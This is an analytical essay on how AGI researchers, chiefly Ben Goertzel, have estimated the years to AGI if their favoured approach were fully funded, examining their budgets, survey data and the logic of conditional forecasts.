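# Researchers' estimates of the time to AGI if their preferred approach were fully funded

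## What the estimates claim

In 2020 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel estimated that his company could build human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) in five to seven years if it raised reasonable funding. AGI means an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive work. Goertzel leads OpenCog, an open-source project to build such a system, and Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) quotes him as thinking the outcome fairly likely. Other researchers have made similar estimates for very different designs. Together, their remarks amount to the claim that competent AGI researchers think human-level AI would take about 5 to 15 years if their preferred approach had enough money and people.

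Researchers working towards AGI estimate that it would take 5 to 15 years if their favoured approach were fully funded, meaning that it had all the money, staff and computing it could use from the first day. Each part of this claim is less precise than it looks. Two researchers who both answer "ten years" may have different machines, budgets and odds of success in mind.

### AGI and high-level machine intelligence

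A single system that could do an accountant's job this month and a patent lawyer's the next, both as well as the people it replaced, would be a fair example of AGI. However, researchers define the term differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this and objects that a definition tied to humans and to cognitive tasks is not general, since it leaves out abilities such as locomotion. The paper's other objection, that a definition nobody can measure hardly counts as one, matters more to anyone who wants to check a forecast.

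*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI, which it defines as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an established model of human cognition. The tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition leaves out physical skills and economically valuable specialised know-how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In principle, a system could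 score 100% on the first measure and still be years short of RAND's standard.

Large surveys mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI, and their definitions vary. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told 2,778 published AI researchers to count HLMI as reached once machines, working without human help, could outdo people at every task and also cost less. They asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI would exist as soon as machines met this standard, even if no hospital used them for surgery. This is a harder target than AGI as most AGI researchers use the word, because it covers every task and requires machines to cost less than human workers.

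Grace and colleagues also asked some of the respondents when machines could carry out every *occupation*, a question nearly identical to the one about HLMI. The HLMI answers gave even odds by 2047, while the occupation answers gave even odds by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. The gap remains in the latest round of the survey, which *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents. AI Impacts, the research project behind the series, collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the new dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. A change of phrasing can therefore move an estimate by several times the width of the 5-to-15-year range.

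Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates even when they share a definition of AGI.

### Dates, odds and conditions

A timeline is any estimate of when AGI will exist. It can be a date ("by 2035"), a length of time ("in twelve years"), or a probability for each year of the century.

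A forecaster's median is the date by which he or she gives AGI a 50% chance of existing, and the 10% date is the same thing for a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey the HLMI median was 2047 and the 10% date was 2027, twenty years earlier. Grace and colleagues got these figures by asking each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, and then fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, the group's forecast is the plain average

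F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t),

and the two dates are the years in which F reaches 0.5 and 0.1. The word "median" has a second use, for the middle person in a group. Both uses can turn up in one result: in the spring of 2026 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

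A researcher who tells an interviewer "seven years" usually does not say which point in their probability distribution that is. It could be the median, or the single most likely year, which tends to come earlier because a project can run decades late but cannot finish before it starts. Someone can think year seven is the most likely year and still think success by then is less likely than not. The number could also be closer to the date by which they see a 10% chance of success, the time the work would take if little went wrong. Goertzel's "fairly likely" suggests better than even odds, which is more specific than most such remarks.

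The most important distinction is between conditional estimates and unconditional forecasts. A conditional estimate gives the time AGI would take if a stated condition held, such as five to seven years given reasonable funding. An unconditional forecast gives a date after accounting for funding, failure and delay, as when a forecaster puts even odds on 2045 after allowing for the chance that the money never comes. Goertzel's undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* gives two answers that are close to this pair. He expected AGI between 2020 and 2035 without a massive and well-managed infusion of funds, and thought three to five years possible with one. Strictly, the first answer is also conditional, because it assumes the infusion doesn't happen. An unconditional forecast would weigh both futures by their likelihood.

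Few published forecasts are unconditional. Respondents answered the HLMI question on the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption. The survey counted a narrower task, such as writing a hit song, as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition assumes a well-funded laboratory for the final stage of the work but doesn't specify how the earlier research was funded. Full funding of a favoured approach is a much stronger assumption because it covers the work from the start.

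Conditional estimates are no less useful than unconditional ones. Sarma and colleagues want more of them, because officials and funders can learn little from an unconditional probability about what their own decisions would change. Funders, for example, need to know what their money would achieve. But a conditional estimate becomes misleading when someone repeats the number without the condition.

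### What the money would pay for

The favoured approaches differ a good deal. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) sorts AGI research into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist work. Roughly, symbolic systems reason with explicit facts and rules, emergentist systems are meant to produce intelligence from many simple units that learn, and hybrids combine the two. Universalist work starts with a mathematical description of an ideal problem-solver and tries to simplify it enough to run on a real computer. Most of the estimates are for more specific programmes than these.

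Integrative cognitive architectures, such as OpenCog, join separate components for memory, language, planning and learning around a shared store of knowledge. Their supporters tend to think that most of the pieces already exist. In a set of short statements from the World Economic Forum (2018), Goertzel said he saw no need for fundamentally new algorithms, only for new ways of connecting existing ones.

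Hand-coded knowledge bases rest on the idea that a machine lacks common sense because people haven't given it enough knowledge. People write facts and rules in a formal language, millions of them if necessary, and a program draws inferences from them. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the best-known attempt.

In brain emulation, researchers would copy a mind without first having to explain how it works. They would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then simulate it on a computer.

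Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward and an environment, often a game or simulated world, and the agent gradually finds behaviour that earns more reward. General ability is supposed to come from environments that are varied and hard enough.

World models learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to the AI system's own actions. A system with a good world model can test plans internally before it acts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for developing world models rather than larger language models.

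Today's chatbots use scaled neural networks, which are very large networks trained on very large amounts of data. Developers expect further gains from more data, more computing and better training methods. The case for this approach relies on scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how performance improves as data and computing increase.

"Enough resources" means something different for each approach. A knowledge base needs people who can write logic, and brain emulation needs microscopes and years of neuroscience. For a large neural network, the main expense is chips and electricity. A rich funder can buy some of these things in a month, but others have to wait for a discovery. Yet the general claim is that every approach would take roughly the same number of years, which is odd enough to need an explanation.

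### What "competent" can mean

Much of the general claim's force comes from the word "competent", which plainly fits in one sense. A researcher who has spent twenty years on an architecture knows which parts work and which are missing, and can often tell a hard problem from a tedious one, which outsiders mostly cannot do.

To turn the list of missing parts into a timeline, someone has to judge how long each part will take, how many unlisted problems will appear, and whether the team will stay together. A record of good technical work doesn't show that a researcher can forecast these things accurately. Grace and colleagues caution that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. The 69-year gap between the respondents' estimates for "every task" and "every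 occupation" fits that warning, because people with a settled view of when machines will match human workers would be unlikely to change it that much in response to different wording.

Technical knowledge is of some help in forecasting AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies, who have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months.

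Experts' estimates could also be much too late. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing open mathematical problem, comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026, though formal validation may take several years. If the proof holds, AI took less than two years to do what the researchers expected to take about thirty.

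It is doubtful how far this applies to AGI estimates. Todd sits on a forecasting panel and chose which forecasts to score, and most of them concerned benchmarks and revenue one or two years ahead. None was about how long a researcher's own design would take to reach human level with funding it lacked. The ranking of the groups also varies. On the eight-hour software tasks, the superforecasters polled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2028, two years earlier than the experts. The safest reading is that technical competence makes a researcher more credible on what remains to be done than on when it will be finished.

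The general claim is about people building towards AGI by a route they believe in, a smaller group than the one AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts draws its respondents from people who publish at the leading AI conferences and in one leading journal, most of whom do not work on AGI as such. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff of the frontier AI companies, which publish less and less in those venues. People building towards AGI know their own route best, but they are also asking for money to pursue it.

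### Where the range comes from

The range of 5 to 15 years is a summary of many remarks from interviews, talks and online discussions, not a measurement. The speakers had different targets and budgets in mind, and plenty of their answers fall outside the range. The statements from the World Economic Forum show this spread. Goertzel expected human-level AI in less than ten years. Marek Rosa, who runs the AI company GoodAI, thought the field was almost there and that human-level AI could arrive any day, but would not commit to three years or to thirty. Hava Siegelmann, then a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did not think the technology was almost there. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) records that among 21 attendees of a 2009 conference on AGI, the median date for even odds of a machine passing the Turing test was 2040, three decades away.

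The range is also closer to ordinary opinion than it used to be. Published AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years, so an estimate of ten years with proper funding was far shorter than the usual forecast. By the end of 2024, the figure in the same survey series had fallen to 18 years, with no special funding assumed.

It remains unclear whether AGI researchers actually say this and how often, why people with such different plans arrive at such similar numbers, and how useful an estimate that assumes full funding is for predicting when AGI will actually exist.

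## What researchers have said about their own approaches

The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel has repeatedly given public estimates of the time to AGI since 2007 or earlier, usually mentioning the money he would need. In 2010 he published a budget detailed enough to list two software testers. Estimates from other researchers that tie a date to a sum of money are harder to find, and most are only a sentence or two long.

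### Goertzel's estimates from 2007 to 2024

In an early 2007 talk, Goertzel (2007) compared two routes to AGI. Researchers could learn how the brain works and reproduce its processes in software, which he expected to take until about 2040 because neuroscientists did not yet understand higher-level thought. Or they could design a mind using the methods of computer science, with cognitive science only as inspiration. Goertzel took the second route and proposed 2020 as a date for it if funders made a concerted effort, which they were not doing. He admitted that he liked the sound of that year. For Novamente, the system his company was building, he estimated five years if he got enough funding and everything went right.

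Summarizing Goertzel's estimate as "five years with funding" omits half of its condition. He considered his route riskier than copying the brain, since the designers might not be clever enough and their designs might fail. Funding removes neither risk, so the five-year estimate was probably closer to his 10% date than to his median.

A few months later, Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* reported his view that an effort modelled on the Manhattan Project could produce general AI in less than a decade. The post also pointed out that, as the head of an AI company, he probably had a vested interest in the idea.

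Goertzel gave a bolder estimate in October 2007, as recorded in *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007). He said that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity", and that one by 2020 should be achievable if people made a concerted effort straight away. Nason explains the Singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human entities that speed up technology until people can no longer take a meaningful part in it. Within a year, Goertzel had given the date 2020 for both powerful AGI and something well beyond it.

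Goertzel's confidence came from Novamente's design, which combined three algorithms. One reasoned with uncertain facts, another evolved small computer programs to meet a specification, and a third selected which knowledge to focus on. Goertzel thought each could in principle produce a thinking machine, but would fail alone because the computing it needed would grow exponentially as problems became more complex. Novamente was supposed to avoid this by having the algorithms pass parts of a problem to one another. For example, the program-evolving algorithm would prune the branches that the reasoning algorithm had to search.

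All of Goertzel's estimates depend on a judgement that other researchers had no strong reason to share: "Basically, we got the AGI design right". If the design works, the remaining work is mostly programming and teaching, and it makes sense to estimate how long a full team would take, but no budget will help if the design is wrong. Goertzel told Nason that most earlier AGI projects had gone wrong for conceptual reasons, not for lack of hardware or funding.

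The time needed to teach the system was also uncertain. Novamente controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world, and in early 2007 its trainers were teaching it to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. Goertzel planned to put the system online, where large numbers of people could teach it. He guessed that it would learn faster than a child, but the time would depend partly on how many people had a reason to teach it, which he could not know.

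By about 2008 he had moved to an open-source design, OpenCogPrime, which was similar to Novamente's. In an online discussion he said it was reasonably likely that this design could lead to human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years. As far as he could recall, every projection he had made about his own work had assumed adequate funding. He had no proof that the design would work and had not rigorously calculated the number of years. He was relying on his best judgement after long discussion with people he respected.

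He also no longer thought the work needed a Manhattan Project. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out with reasonable certainty whether the design was adequate. With care and not too much bad luck, $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" in three years. He thought volunteers might even reach the goal without funding, though that seemed a particularly difficult path.

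Unusually, Goertzel also said how wrong his estimate could be before he would change his plans. If his estimate of 3 to 10 years was off by a factor of five, making it 15 to 50 years, he would consider the work about equally worthwhile. A factor of ten would make him think seriously about switching to brain scanning, quantum computing hardware or a different AGI design. A fivefold error is tolerable for a researcher deciding what to build next, but not for a funder who expects results within a decade.

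His later figures are similar: three to five years in the undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, less than ten in 2018, and five to seven in 2020. The 2020 figure was for OpenCog Hyperon, a new version of his system. In the same interview, quoted by Mind Matters, he gave five to twenty years for human-level AGI in general. At a conference in Panama in early 2024, he thought it plausible that human-level AGI would arrive within three to eight years, but this was a general forecast rather than an estimate of what his own project could do with more money.

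A researcher's preference for one approach includes a view of its rivals. In the 2020 interview, Goertzel expected deep neural networks to "run out of steam fairly soon" and thought that the large AI companies were spending their resources on intellectual dead ends. The "fairly soon" forecast is easier to check than the dates, and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues suggests that it was too pessimistic. Neural networks may still turn out to be a dead end as a route to AGI.

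### The budget for an "AGI toddler"

In 2010 Goertzel had just finished a 900-page book with colleagues on the OpenCogPrime design, by then called CogPrime. He believed that he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine which would run on existing computers, and that the main thing missing was money. AGI enthusiasts often asked him how much, so he set out the minimum team for reasonably fast progress:

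- ten AI developers, mostly strong programmers who also understood the theory;
- five programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently on a network of machines;
- five people for robotics;
- five people to build a virtual world;
- five support staff, namely a system administrator, two software testers, a project manager and someone to look after the documentation;
- Goertzel himself, his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager.

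That makes 33 people. Goertzel assumed an average cost of $130,000 a year each in an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley, which comes to

33 × $130,000 ≈ $4.3 million a year.

With hardware and an office, the total came to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought the same project would cost about $35 million in Silicon Valley and $10 million to $13 million in a country such as Brazil or China, where the project would lose some productivity because part of the team would refuse to move.

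Goertzel's goal was toddler-level AGI, in the form of a robot or animated character that could respond appropriately to a request such as "Build me something surprising out of blocks". He bet that the team could get there in five years, though it might take three, or seven to eight. From there, he thought developers could go on to build human-like minds or systems with specialised abilities far beyond a person's. Below the post, he told a reader that going from a toddler to a Nobel-winning scientist might not take much longer, but he gave no number of years or budget for that step. Citing his figures of $25 million and five years as an estimate for adult-level AGI is therefore a mistake.

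Goertzel listed several things that could go wrong. The design contained multiple unsolved problems, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, which he judged from experience to be tractable. About half the team also needed to have worked on OpenCog or Novamente before, or the team would spend too much of its time learning the system. A donor could have hired 33 good programmers within months, but few programmers already knew the code, and a larger budget would not have quickly increased their number.

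Goertzel had approached a fair number of people rich enough to pay for the project. Many respected it but lacked confidence that it would succeed. A donor who consulted an AI expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away, and no donor was going to read 900 pages. Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration as striking as the launch of Sputnik to change funders' minds, but he needed the money to build it.

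### Whether the condition was ever met

In 2007, Goertzel estimated that his own approach would take five years to reach AGI if fully funded. In 2020, he estimated five to seven years. The time remaining, by his estimates, had not fallen in thirteen years, which suggests that they were wrong.

Goertzel's defence is that the five years never began, because the project was never fully funded. In early 2007 Novamente had three people working on it full time. The 2010 plan required 33 people for five years, or 165 person-years of work. Three people would need 55 years to do that much, even if the work divided perfectly and nobody left. For most of the time since 2001, he and his colleagues had paid their bills by consulting in bioinformatics, finance and language processing. Their customers wanted fairly simple tools, and none would pay for a system that could understand itself. In 2010 he expected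 to have a handful of people working full time for two years on an OpenCog application, plus some graduate students at Xiamen University, which was far fewer people than his plan required.

The defence is logically valid, since an estimate that depends on funding can stay the same for decades without being wrong if the funding never comes. However, three facts from his own history count against the defence.

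Goertzel had funding for one earlier project, at Webmind, the company he worked at before Novamente. Webmind lasted from 1998 to 2001 and had more than 120 employees, including an AGI research team of 45. If the team was at full strength for three years, it put in about 135 person-years, more than four-fifths of what the 2010 plan called for. Goertzel described CogPrime as the same design he had been refining since about 1996, and he valued the Webmind work partly because it taught him what not to do. He could fairly answer that the design was immature, that 45 was the team's peak size, and that the money ran out. Even so, a well-staffed attempt at an early version of his approach did not produce toddler-level AGI.

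Goertzel's estimate of how much of the work was finished also hardly changed. He put Novamente at about 40% complete in early 2007 and the implementation of CogPrime at about 40% in 2010. He warned that the figure depended on how one measured it, and that he and his colleagues had chosen the finished parts largely to suit paying projects. The design may also have grown. Still, the estimate did not rise over three years of partly funded work, so it is hard to be confident that full funding would have finished the rest on schedule.

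Finally, Goertzel's list of obstacles grew. In 2007 he told Nason that hardware would not be the limit, and in 2010 he thought existing computers were enough. By 2020 he was naming lack of funding and a computing infrastructure poorly suited to AGI as the two main obstacles. Computers had become much cheaper and faster in the meantime, which should have brought the goal nearer if his earlier statements were right.

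Goertzel also gained access to more money in December 2017, when SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services that he founded, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. This was more than the whole 2010 budget, but it did not fund the experiment he had proposed, because the money was for a marketplace and not for 33 people working on CogPrime. Three years later he and his colleagues were building a new version of OpenCog and still looking for "reasonable funding". He did not say how much that would be, so a critic cannot show that the condition was met. The 2010 budget is much more useful because anyone can compare it with what a project received.

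None of this refutes Goertzel's estimates. The unchanged horizon is weak evidence against them, for the reason he gives, and Webmind is better evidence because it came closest to the conditions he asked for.

### Other people who attached money to a date

Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Tennessee, said in 2009 that AGI equivalent to a human adult could exist by 2019. Like Goertzel, he expected a "baby" AI to come first. He thought funding would then largely cease to be a problem, because everyone would see that AGI was within reach. His estimate therefore depends on funders recognising a promising early system and paying for the rest. Goertzel hoped his Sputnik moment would prompt the same reaction.

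The largest sums come from one of the 21 people who answered the survey at the 2009 AGI conference. In the blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), the respondent argued that a well-designed project with $2 billion to $4 billion could almost certainly reach human-level AGI in ten years. The project would initially give many teams $10 million to $30 million each, then gradually shift the money to those with the best results. The respondent added that well under $500 million would be enough if the right people ran the project and worked on it, but that the government would have trouble identifying them.

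The difference between the two sums is roughly the cost of not knowing whose approach is correct. The larger sum is at least four times the smaller, even in the view of someone very optimistic about the outcome. Estimates for a single favoured approach leave this cost out because the researchers who make them believe they already know which approach to fund. The respondent also left out the money that companies and governments would spend over the decade on electronics, computer science and narrower kinds of AI, all of which would benefit the AGI project without the project paying for it.

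Around 2014 a programmer who had followed OpenCog's code since its release gave even shorter times in an online discussion. He thought AGI was one to two decades away at the current pace, but that a project that didn't have to worry about money could build it from published designs in about five years. He noted that this agreed with what the leaders of the project he had in mind were saying. He estimated that his own unpublished simplification of CogPrime would take two years with unlimited resources, or perhaps three to four with the right people in a basement. He wanted to build a "seed" AI, a system that starts out less capable than a person, unable even to use human language, and improves by modifying itself.

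One participant in the discussion thought all the pieces of AGI already existed and only needed putting together. A computer scientist with recent doctoral training in machine learning disagreed, saying that twenty years was at the very early end of what was plausible and that two to five years was impossible at any level of funding, because nobody had any idea how to do it. Another participant accepted that most of the pieces were available but thought that combining them was the hard part, much as neuroscientists understood many modules of the brain better than how those modules work together.

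Most of the estimates from people who favour integrated architectures depend mainly on whether joining the parts is engineering or requires discoveries. If it is engineering, more engineers will finish it sooner and a schedule is reasonable, but if it requires discoveries, extra money buys more attempts and doesn't make it possible to predict when one will succeed. Outsiders had difficulty assessing the programmer's case because he considered his design too dangerous to publish. He also conceded that AI researchers, himself included, had a poor record of predicting AI, and advised people to learn the field and form their own view.

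In *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence*, a long series of answers on an internet forum, Starglider gave no number of years when people asked how soon AGI would come. He described himself as the technical director of a small start-up developing automated software engineering. He planned to attempt general AI later and thought he would need more funding and good staff to have any realistic chance. He thought researchers simulating the brain would get there eventually through steady work, but that someone might also design an AGI at any time through insight, which nobody can predict. He also thought good programmers were easy to find compared with people able to design an AI.

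Starglider is one pseudonymous practitioner, so his answers don't show how common his view is. They do show that a researcher can believe funding is necessary without believing that it determines when AGI will arrive. He also said that, in his experience, overconfident researchers were usually engaged in wishful thinking of the kind "I can't see why this won't work" rather than boasting about their own brilliance.

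In a 2020 update, Starglider wrote that research had concentrated so heavily on deep neural networks that every other approach was getting "only a trickle of attention". This helps Goertzel's defence, since it means that most alternatives never had the people their supporters wanted. But Starglider explained the concentration by saying that neural networks had solved hard, commercially relevant problems and were relatively easy to apply to new tasks. That is less helpful to the defence, because it suggests that funders had paid for the approach that was already producing results.

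### How similar the estimates really are

The table lists the estimates that depend on money or some other concentrated effort. Where the speaker gave a calendar year, the last column shows the number of years from the statement to that year.

| Speaker and date | Approach | Resources assumed | Target | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, early 2007 | Computer-science methods in general | Concerted funding of the field | Powerful AGI | 13 |
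| Goertzel, early 2007 | Novamente | Enough funding, and everything goes right | AGI | 5 |
| Goertzel, spring 2007, in Futurismic | Not specified | A "Manhattan Project" effort | Viable general AI | Under 10 |
| Goertzel, October 2007, to Nason | Novamente in virtual worlds | A concerted focus, starting at once | Singularity | 8 to 13 |
| Goertzel, about 2008 | OpenCogPrime | Adequate funding | Human-level AGI | 3 to 10 |
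| Arel, 2009 | Not specified | Funding that follows a "baby" AI | Adult human level | 10 |
| Respondent, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* | Many competing teams, or the right people | $2–4 billion, or under $500 million | Human-level AGI | 10 |
| Goertzel, 2010 | CogPrime | 33 people, $25 million | AGI toddler | 5 (3 to 8) |
| OpenCog supporter, about 2014 | Published integrative designs | Money no concern | Seed AI | 5 |
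| OpenCog supporter, about 2014 | His simplified CogPrime | Money no concern | Seed AI | 2 |
| Goertzel, undated, *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* | Not specified | Massive, well-managed funding | Human-level AGI | 3 to 5 |
| Goertzel, 2020, in Mind Matters | OpenCog Hyperon | "Reasonable funding" | Human-level AGI | 5 to 7 |

Seven of the twelve estimates lie entirely within 5 to 15 years. Four more overlap that range but extend below five years, and the supporter's two-year figure falls below it. None exceeds 15 years. At first sight this is decent support for the general claim, though if anything these researchers were slightly less cautious than the claim implies.

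However, eight of the twelve estimates come from Goertzel, and the other four from three people. One of the three based his figures partly on Goertzel's project, and another had filled in a survey about AGI timelines that Goertzel helped to run. The agreement is therefore mostly among Goertzel's own estimates. The estimates also come from a narrow part of the field, since half are explicitly for Novamente, OpenCog or designs derived from them. The table includes no advocates of hand-coded knowledge bases or brain emulation. Goertzel did give a date for the brain-based route, about 2040, but that was 33 years away and he did not favour the approach.

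The estimates also differ in their targets. Four are for a Singularity, a toddler-level AI and two versions of a seed AI, rather than human-level AGI. Of the other eight, five lie entirely within the range, and those five come from only three people.

The budgets vary even more, where the speakers gave one. Goertzel wanted $25 million for a toddler-level AI and thought $100 million over a decade would be ample to settle whether his design could reach human level. The survey respondent wanted $2 billion to $4 billion for human-level AGI, at least twenty times as much, and estimated ten years, which is also the top of Goertzel's range. If the speakers had calculated their times from the amount of work and the number of people they could hire, such different budgets would be unlikely to give such similar times. Only the 2010 plan contains anything like this calculation, and in it Goertzel assumed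 five years and then worked out the cost.

A list of funding appeals will also contain mostly short estimates, whatever AGI researchers as a whole believe. People who think their approach needs forty years however much money it gets have little reason to publish a budget, and nobody is likely to ask them for one.

### Researchers who already have money

Several well-known critics of relying on larger language models have also given dates, but without making them conditional on full funding for their preferred approach. Yann LeCun, who favours world models, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which fits the range. He was then at Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, and has since left to start his own company.

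The games programmer John Carmack founded Keen Technologies to work on AGI and raised $20 million for it in 2022. In early 2023 he estimated a 60% chance of initial success by 2030, about seven years away. The amount he raised is close to Goertzel's 2010 budget, and the target, as with the toddler, is a first convincing system, not a finished one. Unlike Goertzel, Carmack gave a probability and already had the money.

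Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who began working with Carmack in 2023, had been more cautious. In 2015 he gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, so his median was 25 years away. His forecast, too, did not assume that his preferred methods would be fully funded.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. His company had raised about $3 billion by then, roughly 120 times the money in Goertzel's 2010 plan.

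## How the funding condition changes an estimate

A researcher can truthfully say that an approach would take "10 years if funded" even when the chance of AGI within 15 years is only 18%, because the estimate excludes the wait for money. It usually also excludes the time to hire a team and build whatever the team needs. When the researcher assumes that the approach is right, as Goertzel did in 2007, the estimate also excludes the chance that it fails.

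The assumption about the design is separate from the funding condition. Researchers believe it, so they seldom state it. Someone who repeats "10 years if funded" word for word may therefore still leave it out.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being workable, meaning that a well-funded team could eventually reach AGI with it. Suppose also that funding arrives in year 5. If the approach is workable, it has a 50% chance of leading to AGI by year 15, 10 years after funding arrives. If it is not workable, people using other approaches have a 10% chance of reaching AGI by year 15.

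Let w be the chance that the approach is workable, f the chance that its team then succeeds in time, and r the chance that another route succeeds if it isn't. The chance of AGI by year 15 is

P = w × f + (1 − w) × r = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%.

The researcher's "10 years" describes only f. It is the median time for a workable approach, starting on the day the money arrives.

The calculation ignores other routes in the first branch, where the favoured approach is workable, but another team could still succeed there if the favoured team fails. Giving other routes the same independent 10% chance in that branch would raise its chance of success from 50% to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%, and the total to 19%. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the other routes were more likely to succeed.

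Other inputs matter more. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest fixed. The estimate for a team with less time is based on the assumption that a workable approach has the same chance of success in every year of funded work.

| Change to one input | Chance of AGI by year 15 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The approach is 60% likely to be workable | 34% |
| The approach is 90% likely to be workable | 46% |
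| The team spends two years hiring and training before it starts | 17% |
| Funding arrives in year 10 | 14% |
| Funding has only a 30% chance of ever arriving, and the team gets nowhere without it | 11% |
| Other routes have a 30% chance | 34% |

A believer who gives the approach a 90% chance of being workable and a sceptic who gives it 20% would therefore forecast 46% and 18%. Both could accept "10 years if funded, provided that it works", so arguing about the schedule would not resolve their disagreement about the design.

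The forecast's median is later still, at about year 68 if success continued to arrive at the same rates after year 15. The favoured approach can contribute at most 20 percentage points, mostly in the first few decades, so later increases come mainly from the slower routes. A constant rate over seven decades is a doubtful assumption, but the calculation shows that one person could consistently estimate 10 years for the project and nearly 70 for AGI to arrive by any route.

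Some forecasters make this kind of adjustment openly. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the economy, and distinguishes an unconditional forecast from the results of a model based on computing power. The unconditional forecast allows for delays, including substantial expected regulation, and for the possibility that the model is wrong. Its median is 20 to 30 years away, with a long tail of later dates.

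### Two meanings of "if funded"

The worked example keeps the chance that the approach is workable at 20% after the money arrives. This is correct if somebody simply hands over the money, but the chance should rise if the forecaster learns that well-informed funders examined several approaches and chose this one, because their choice is evidence that it looked promising.

Suppose that such funders would back a workable approach 60% of the time and an unworkable one 20% of the time. On learning that they had backed this one, the forecaster should raise the chance that it is workable to

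(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%.

The chance of AGI by year 15 then rises from 18% to about 27%. The money buys the same people and machines in both cases. If the funders were following fashion and backed good and bad approaches equally often, their choice would not be evidence that the approach is good, and the forecast would stay at 18%.

Statisticians write the two quantities as P(A | B), the chance of A when B is observed, and P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself reduces the risk only a little, if at all.

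The essay criticizes futarchy, a proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets. In these markets, people bet on an outcome, and the bets are cancelled unless a stated event happens first. The price would reflect what the event reveals as well as what it causes. In one of the essay's examples, someone thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, so a ticket that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to them. But if the seller first scans the coin, and refunds the money unless the scan finds at least a 50% chance of heads, the ticket is worth at least 50 cents. The buyer's opinion of the coin hasn't changed, but they now get their money back if the scan finds a lower chance. In the same way, a forecaster should give better odds to "this approach, if it passes a serious review and wins funding" than to "this approach, if a donor pays for it tomorrow".

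A common cause can produce the same effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses an imaginary market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. In the example, whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both her chances of winning and the risk of attack, so the two are correlated even though electing her doesn't cause the attack. For AGI, the obvious common cause is an impressive early system, which would attract money and show that AGI was closer than people had thought. Arel's 2009 estimate depends on such a system, a "baby" AI that persuades funders to pay for the rest. Most of the reason for optimism in his scenario comes from the baby AI, so a funder who paid the same sum without seeing one should be less optimistic.

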